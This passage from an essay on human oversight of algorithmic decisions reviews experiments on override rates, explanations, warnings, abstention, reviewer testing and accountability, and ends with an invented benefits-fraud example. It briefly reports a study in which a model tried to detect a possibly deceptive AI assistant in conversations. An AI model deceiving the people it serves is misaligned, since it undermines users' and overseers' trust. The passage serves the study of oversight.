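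In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with a verdict on each from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose listings so that the AI agreed with a panel of three car experts 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, or the model's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or both. The values in the sensitivity column come from applying the formula to the paper's figures.

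| What participants saw | Overrides of wrong verdicts | Overrides of right verdicts | Sensitivity | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 36.4% | 27.9% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 40.0% | 28.1% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| With both | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

The richest screen raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but sensitivity barely changed. Participants mostly just agreed with the AI more often. They caught fewer of its mistakes but also rejected fewer of its correct verdicts, which were three times as common as the mistakes. If the AI had been right on only 25% of the listings and people had overridden it at the same rates, the richest screen would have lowered accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

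Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, better than any of the four groups. Across the experiment, participants overrode 30.5% of verdicts, and about two thirds of those overrides were mistakes. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI also did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

Showing participants the two separate verdicts had almost no effect when the verdicts conflicted. When the verdicts agreed, participants who could see the agreement overrode 25.0% of wrong verdicts, compared with 37.5% for those who couldn't. But the agreement was not evidence that the overall verdict was right, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

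In a real system, such a conflict might well be a sign of error, and people who saw the outcomes of their decisions might learn to use it. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict implies about the system's reliability.

### Explanations and evidence

An explanation of a model's verdict on a car price describes how the model reached it, but doesn't necessarily give the buyer anything new to check it against. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a similar problem when they asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising a specific effort instead of just saying "good job". Participants judged 20 responses without help and 20 with each of four displays. All four showed GPT-4's label of the praise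 as effective or ineffective, and some added written reasons, highlighted phrases or both. The label was right 80% of the time.

Written reasons made people accept more labels, both right and wrong. On average, participants overrode 29% of wrong labels when they saw the label alone and 23% when they also saw reasons. For right labels, the figures were 17% and 14%. Sensitivity to whether a label was wrong was 0.41 with the label alone and 0.35 with reasons. Reasons did not significantly improve accuracy, although people who saw them took about 11 seconds per response instead of 6.

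Seeing the label had a larger effect than any explanation of it. When participants worked without AI, their answers differed from GPT-4's hidden label 47% of the time when that label was wrong and 24% of the time when it was right. That is a sensitivity of 0.65, so people disagreed with the AI more selectively when they couldn't see its answer. They were still less accurate without AI (about 71%, compared with 72% to 75% with it) because the label was usually right.

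The tutors overrode more labels than the other participants did, both wrong ones (30% against 20%) and right ones (18% against 11%). These rates imply almost the same sensitivity for both groups, about 0.4, so the tutors were more sceptical of the AI but no better at telling its wrong labels from its right ones.

People did much better in a fact-checking experiment that let them read the evidence behind each verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

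Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. If choosing more research counts as an override, their sensitivity was about 1.0, roughly three times that of the people judging car prices. Sensitivity was between 0.98 and 1.03 in all three groups, so the explanations made almost no difference to it.

The documents are a plausible reason for the better result. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed an AI's links to outside sources. Putting the evidence one click away, on the same screen, seems to get people to read it.

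Everyone in the experiment could open the documents, so we can't tell how people would have done without them. The claims may simply have been easier to judge than car prices. Participants could also choose more research without penalty and without saying that the AI was wrong, which is an easier choice than that of a caseworker who has to justify an override.

Participants also seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the checking. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. The reduced checking did no measurable harm here, but it would matter if an explanation left out the decisive record, as employees at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say their tool's summaries do. Documents supplied by the system can't include private information such as Killinger's driving licence.

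### Warnings about error

In an experiment described earlier, people copied a fictitious AI's mistakes about images of tissue and kept making them after the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning would prevent this. In the first of three experiments, with 175 participants, they told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave a third no figure.

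The two figures mean the same thing, but people who were told about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. In a second experiment, with 198 participants, a more general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias that people picked up. In the third, with 243 participants, people who had both the warning and the AI's help still made more errors than people who classified the images without AI.

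A fall in the number of wrong suggestions people follow doesn't by itself show higher sensitivity, since people who become suspicious of everything will also reject more right suggestions. A general warning doesn't identify which output is wrong, so it can raise sensitivity only by getting people to look at evidence that would reveal the error, such as the cells in Vicente and Matute's images. A police officer who reads a similar warning next to a face match learns nothing about that match. He may become more willing to believe a suspect's licence, but also a bare denial.

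Warnings are therefore most useful when people have the evidence in front of them but have stopped looking at it, as in Skitka's flight simulator.

### Answering before seeing the output

Cognitive forcing designs make people stop and think before they can accept an output, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort from people. Over-reliance can fall without any gain in sensitivity, though, because people who have committed to an answer may also reject more right outputs. Making people wait is not enough either, since participants in the car-price experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing and still had low sensitivity.

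In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged things such as skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, news headlines and possible deepfakes. The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong.

People kept their initial answer 80% of the time when it was right and 66% of the time when it was wrong, and their sensitivity was only 0.43. In these data, the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people lost more by keeping wrong answers than they gained by keeping right ones.

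This analysis did not compare answering before seeing the output with answering afterwards, so it doesn't show how much answering first contributed to the resistance. Participants in the drone experiment also answered first, and they usually reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first therefore doesn't guarantee that people will resist a wrong output, but it does leave a record that an agency can use to check how often its reviewers gave up a right answer.

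### Combining separate judgements

Reviewers can judge a case without seeing the system's answer. In independent aggregation, a person and an AI judge the same case separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Berger and colleagues tested a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the AI agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority answer is used.

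Suppose that people are right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. The chance of a right decision is then:

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person correctly sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong, and the AI and the second person outvote them. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the three terms are 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which add up to about 83%. The combination is more accurate than one person or the AI alone, and nobody has to judge whether to trust the AI.

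To test this on real decisions, Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given without AI, formed every possible pair of people for each case, and worked out what the rule would have decided. They used over 41,000 recorded judgements, but no one carried out the procedure live. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average of 4.45.

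They also compared it with 16 displays that explained the AI's advice. The rule did better than 11 of them, about as well as two, and worse than three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a second person would be nearly guessing and couldn't reliably settle a disagreement.

Despite the average gain, when the AI was wrong the rule did about 12 points worse than showing people the AI's advice. If the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's advice gave up a right answer only 20% of the time. A case that misleads an AI often misleads people too, but the formula assumes that their errors are unrelated.

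Most of the gain came from siding with the AI more often. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who saw its advice. The second person's sensitivity was 0.48, only slightly above the 0.43 for people who saw the advice. On these averages, following the AI in every disagreement would have worked about as well as asking the second person. But in some of the ten datasets, the combination beat the AI alone.

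The rule also requires a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and an agency with a backlog may not have one. A second person who gets only the original file may never see the evidence that persuaded the first.

### Withholding doubtful outputs

A system can also give no output when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and withholds 20 outputs, 12 of which would have been wrong. The reviewer then sees 80 outputs, of which 8 are wrong, so the share of wrong outputs falls from 20% to 10% even if the reviewer is no better at spotting them. However, the reviewer has to decide the other 20 cases without help.

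In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI's withholding of advice on some decisions affects people's willingness to take the advice it does give. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, each with two good options and several bad ones. One group got advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and got no advice on two of the eight decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

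Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38.2% switched in the group that always got advice and 53.3% in the group with abstention. Among everyone else, the figures were 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers think abstention helped the self-rated experts because it gave them fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own opinions.

These results can't show whether sensitivity changed, because the AI always recommended one of the good options, leaving no wrong advice to reject. The researchers also withheld advice at random, so the AI was no better at choosing when to advise, yet the self-rated experts became more willing to follow it. A company might get the same increase just by describing its system as selective, and its customers would then accept more wrong advice as well.

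Abstention can remove wrong outputs only if the system can identify which ones are doubtful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5-mini could do this. In one part of the test, the model had to determine whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in each of 306 conversations. It was right about 77% of the time, but its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so withholding the least confident answers would have removed about the same proportion of right answers as wrong ones.

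The researchers also tried using the human answer when the AI's confidence was low. Over 952 questions on a range of subjects, this raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study. Even a perfect method for choosing between the human and AI answers could have added only 8.9 points, because people were seldom right when the AI was wrong.

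### Showing two answers or splitting the question

Xu and colleagues then tried two ways of helping people answer the questions the AI was least confident about. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They got 38.3% of 122 questions right, compared with 28.4% for people working alone and 37.7% for the AI alone.

Most of the gain came from questions the AI answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the AI's own answer was wrong, accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. In those cases, 61.0% of participants still adopted a suggestion, compared with 77.0% when the AI was right.

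The 61% figure overstates how gullible people were. About 22% of the participants who adopted a suggestion in those cases got the question right, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time. Many of these questions had several possible answers, so participants who noticed that the AI was wrong still had to find a better answer. On average, people were about as accurate with the wrong suggestions as they would have been alone.

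In the other approach, the AI split each question into about nine parts and answered them, and participants had to give their own answers to the parts it was unsure about. The AI then put together a final answer. This avoided the pattern in which people improved mainly when the AI was right. But when the AI's original answer was wrong, the final answer was right 20.5% of the time, barely more than the 19.3% for people working alone. When the original answer was right, the final answer was right only 35.8% of the time, compared with 43.5% for people alone.

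The researchers suggest that splitting the question into parts reduced over-reliance because participants worked without seeing the AI's answers. That explanation is doubtful, because they describe a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer next to each part.

Splitting did raise accuracy on some kinds of question, from 35% to 54% on questions about long texts and from 32% to 49% on questions that required searching the web. It failed completely on the 17 conversations with a possibly deceptive assistant. For example, the AI would divide a conversation about gardening into questions about the gardening advice. None of them were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so participants could answer every question correctly and still have no chance to report the deception.

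## Changing who reviews and with what powers

Contrary evidence can change the outcome only if someone who has seen it has the power to act on it. A clearer screen can't help a reviewer who has no way to get a missing payslip, or who isn't allowed to cancel the debt once the payslip arrives.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists twelve assumptions about human review that often turn out to be wrong. One is that reviewers have real authority. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

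The EDPS adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The table adds what happens to the affected person during the review and to the faulty record afterwards, which these conditions leave out.

| Requirement | A failure it answers | Support |
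|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can get evidence the system didn't use | Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each rejection | Experiments, though none tests this power in a working office |
| The reviewer can reverse the result | Ofqual's advisers couldn't change how it used the algorithm | Necessary by definition, but harmful if reviewers judge badly |
| The decision has no effect until the review ends | Uber drivers couldn't earn through the app while suspended | Argument alone |
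| Someone corrects the source record | Jager's misleading report went on to Reno's prosecutors | Argument alone |
| Accepting and rejecting an output require equal written reasons | Polish counsellors had to justify only their changes | Argument alone |

### Getting evidence and acting on it

Giving reviewers access to outside evidence has the best support. With such access, the Allegheny County call workers resisted wrong risk scores, and the radiologists became more accurate when they saw a patient's clinical history.

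Those people received the evidence or had it close at hand. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a reviewer that had to search for it, but this reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model checked financial briefs, some of which contained one planted wrong figure, and could look up lines in company statements. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. In one experiment, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed it. People may be less reliable, since Officer Jager found the contrary evidence and explained it away.

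Formal authority may not be enough to reverse a result. The EDPS reports that some Polish job-centre managers discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles, although the rules allowed them. Overrides can also cause harm. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. An agency could require a second reviewer for any override that makes the result harsher, but in the Spanish domestic-violence case the dangerous override lowered the risk rating.

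### Suspending the decision and correcting the record

The EDPS points out that a system that selects people for arrest can harm them before anyone reviews its output, even if the police later release them. Green adds that a right to request a review leaves people to act on their own after the decision has already hurt them. These are good reasons to suspend a decision until it is reviewed, but they aren't evidence that suspension makes the review more accurate.

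Suspension also does harm when the output is right, because a fraudster keeps getting paid. The interim measure can be milder than the final decision. For example, a bank can hold one suspicious transfer without closing the customer's account.

If a reviewer cancels a debt but doesn't correct the wrong wage figure behind it, the same debt may reappear the next month. According to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication, it is often unclear whether people can contest the data behind a decision or the use of an algorithm to make it. A review procedure should let the reviewer correct the data and send the correction to everyone who received the original.

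A false face match can be harder to correct because every record may be accurate. The casino's photograph of M.E. shows M.E., and Killinger will still look like M.E. on his next visit. To stop the alert from returning, the casino would have to record that Killinger is a different person, which could mean keeping an innocent man's face on file. It should ask Killinger whether he would prefer that to the risk of another alert.

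### Equal reasons for agreeing and disagreeing

Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions only when they reject a machine's output gives busy reviewers a reason to agree with it. Even the European Data Protection Supervisor's advice on training mentions explanations only for rejected outputs. Green includes written justification for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

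Requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they accept or override removes the difference in paperwork but not the difference in blame. In the earlier invented example, where a wrong override brought five times as much blame as a wrong acceptance, a reviewer with equal paperwork would still need to be 83% sure the machine was wrong before overriding it, down from 92%. An agency that equalizes the paperwork but punishes only wrong overrides will change little.

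Reviewers may also start pasting the same sentence into every acceptance. A form could make this harder with a field for the strongest evidence against the chosen result, since that evidence differs from case to case.

### Choosing the reviewers

People differ widely in how well they recognize faces. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, compared people's judgements of how similar faces were with those of six face-recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 participants also took a standard test of face-recognition ability. People who were better at recognizing faces matched the AI's judgements at least 15% more often, depending on the system, according to Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

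In CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), Dobolyi says the average person may be no better than a given model, and that reviewers need "a measure of how good a person is at this task". Job experience is a poor substitute. In a 2014 test, passport officers were no better on average than untrained people at matching unfamiliar faces, and individual officers scored from 57% to 95%.

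The study by Dobolyi and colleagues measured how closely people agreed with the systems, not how well they caught false matches. Someone who is excellent at recognizing faces may see the same resemblance between two strangers that led the software to match them. An agency should therefore test reviewers on pairs of faces whose identities it knows, including lookalikes that its own system has wrongly matched. The race of the faces sometimes affected how closely people and systems agreed, so the test should also include the range of faces that reviewers will see at work.

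Skilled people can still improve on an algorithm's accuracy. Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate* describes work by NIST, the American standards agency, and three universities. Trained face examiners paired with an algorithm were more accurate than pairs of examiners or the best algorithms alone. But this result dates from 2018, and it concerns specialists rather than police officers comparing two photographs.

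Skill doesn't help if the reviewer puts the employer's interests first. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a reason to use reviewers from outside the department that gains from the decision, although the experiments didn't test whether outsiders do better.

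The legal scholar Johann Laux would go further and design review on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or wrong. His proposals include fixed terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, and a right to challenge the result in court. The EDPS warns that this might not work where the organization's norms are biased.

### What affected people prefer

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked people how they would want a city to detect illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 participants scenarios in which a machine decided either alone or with a person. Participants rated the machine and person together as more capable and better-intentioned than the machine alone. They also tended to think the process was fairer when they thought the decision-maker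 was capable and honest. Two earlier comparisons had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between the two arrangements.

These ratings don't show that human reviewers are more accurate. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. The preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. Both a claimant with a genuine payslip and a fraudster with a convincing story have good reason to want a reviewer they can influence.

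People's preferences about reviewers still matter, because they are unlikely to send evidence to a reviewer they consider useless. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) argues that few critics of algorithms have considered what consumers want, and that policy should treat high-stakes decisions differently from minor ones.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airport security staff rarely see a real weapon in a bag, so a month without incidents is poor evidence that they would spot one. Threat Image Projection software inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image at unpredictable times, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught or missed it. The EDPS recommends the idea for keeping reviewers attentive but gives no figures on how much it improves detection.

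An agency can likewise add outputs that it knows to be wrong to its reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose it plants 100 errors and the reviewers catch 40. The best estimate of their detection rate is 40%, but another 100 errors would probably give a somewhat different result. The usual margin for a 95% range is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share caught × share missed ÷ number planted)

This gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the detection rate is roughly 30% to 50%. Planting 400 errors would halve the margin. For a single reviewer who catches 4 out of 10, the range is roughly 15% to 70%, which is far too wide for ranking staff. The calculation also treats each error as an independent trial. If two people reviewed all 100 errors, the result describes those two people better than the office as a whole.

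The agency also needs to count how many correct outputs the reviewers reject, because someone who rejected 40% of all outputs at random would catch about 40% of planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and rejected 10% of correct outputs. That is a sensitivity of about 1.1, close to that of the fact-checkers who could open the documents behind each verdict. But the study counted an error as caught when an expert gave it a low agreement score. A reviewer in an office can doubt an output and still let it stand, so an agency should count changed decisions.

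The agency could test whether contrary evidence affects reviewers' decisions by planting the same wrong match in two similar files, one with a valid licence and one with only a denial. If reviewers reject the match equally often in both, the licence is having no effect.

An agency can plant only errors that it has thought of. Officials who believed that averaging a year's income was sound would not have planted a debt calculated that way as an error. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and staff who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. The agency must also remove every planted case before it affects a real person.

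Reviewers may need separate tests of whether they notice missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where information had been deleted from the paper. People may not have the same weakness, but a test containing only inserted mistakes would reveal little about how reviewers handle a summary that leaves out a decisive medical record. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and we don't know how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

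### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Using tested reviewers would answer only part of Green's objection to human oversight policies. He examined 41 such policies for government algorithms and concluded that they can make matters worse. Officials worry that a system makes mistakes, so they require a human to check it. If the human can't catch the mistakes, the requirement reassures the officials even though the mistakes remain. They may then adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected, and blame the employee when it fails.

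Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit based on a face match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said face recognition had not failed, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

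Green makes a related criticism of a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that the court's concerns about error remain if it can.

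He would ban police face recognition outright, even if reviewers were perfect, because he thinks some uses are unjust however accurate the system is.

For any system that isn't banned, Green proposes that an agency justify it before using it. The agency would have to show that the system is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If staff are supposed to catch errors, the agency would also need evidence that they can. It would test the arrangement on ordinary people, then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

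Robodebt should have failed this test, because anyone comparing averaged income with real payslips would have found false debts. But a government that ignored years of public criticism might also have approved a bad report. None of the policies Green reviewed required agencies to test people and algorithms together before launch, so he argues for the full procedure without results from its use.

### The cost of more review

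People who decide without a machine also make mistakes. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If caseworkers alone get 15% of cases wrong and a system gets 10% wrong, delaying the system for a year leads to 5 extra errors per 100 cases that year. Ahmed Abbasi, who worked on the face-recognition study with Dobolyi, argues in the article from Notre Dame's Lucy Family Institute that people rightly scrutinize AI for bias but often overlook human fallibility.

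Green can answer that his proposal already includes this comparison, since the agency must show that the algorithm improves human decisions. But when the evidence is unclear, he would usually let humans decide alone, without requiring proof that they decide well. A fairer test would give the same sample of past cases to staff alone, the system alone, and staff using the system. It should also examine who suffers from each kind of error, because a system can make the same mistake for everyone with an irregular income.

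Reviewing every output can also do more harm than good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones and reject 10% of the right ones. They correct 20 errors and introduce 95 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 125. The reviews are worthwhile only if wrongly accepting an output is at least 4.75 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If each review takes two hours, reviewing all 1,000 outputs also takes the agency 2,000 hours while people wait.

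Now suppose the agency reviews only the 100 cases in which the affected person sends in evidence, and 40 of those outputs are wrong. At the same rates, reviewers spend 200 hours, correct 16 errors and introduce 6, so the total number of wrong outputs falls from 50 to 40. However, nobody reviews the 10 wrong outputs about people who sent no evidence.

Reviewing a random sample of uncontested cases would help the agency find faults that affect people who don't contest their outcomes. But the EDPS notes that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm and doesn't directly help people outside the sample. Oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer, so *Beyond accuracy* (2026) recommends recording who can scrutinize an assessment and what triggers action.

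### An identity alert under the redesigned procedure

In an invented example, a benefits agency uses face recognition to find people who claim under two names. The system flags two claimants, Ana Duarte and Ruth Bell, as the same person. In past investigations, 60% of these alerts were right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1.

The agency continues to pay Duarte for up to two weeks while it investigates. Across 100 such alerts, at $300 a week, the agency pays up to $36,000 to the 60 people who really are claiming twice, some of which it may recover, while the 40 innocent people can still pay their rent.

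Duarte learns from a letter that her photograph resembles that of another claimant, who attended an interview at the agency on 3 March at 10 a.m. The letter includes a question about where Duarte was at that time but omits Bell's name. She replies that she was working in a hospital laundry.

The reviewer works outside the fraud department and has passed a test on lookalike faces. She can see that the two women look alike, but the system flagged them for that reason, so she looks for evidence that doesn't depend on their faces. Before she starts looking, she writes down what would count against the alert, such as proof that the women were in different places at the same time, and what would support it, such as a shared bank account.

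She finds no shared account. She then calls the hospital on a number from its website, and the hospital sends a record showing that Duarte clocked in at 8 a.m. and out at 4 p.m. on 3 March. Suppose that half of innocent claimants could produce such a record, but only 1% of people claiming twice could, perhaps because a colleague clocked in for them. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 50, so the odds that the alert is right fall from 1.5 to 0.03, and the probability falls from 60% to about 3%.

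The reviewer cancels the alert without needing a supervisor's approval. On the form, she gives the work record as her reason and the resemblance as the strongest evidence for upholding the alert. Upholding it would have required the same two entries. Both photographs are accurate, so she records that the two claimants are different people, which stops the system from flagging the pair again. The correction also goes to the fraud department, which received the original alert.

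If the hospital had never employed Duarte and both benefits had gone into one bank account, the reviewer would have upheld the alert. Duarte could then have appealed to a different reviewer, and the agency would have had $600 to recover from her.
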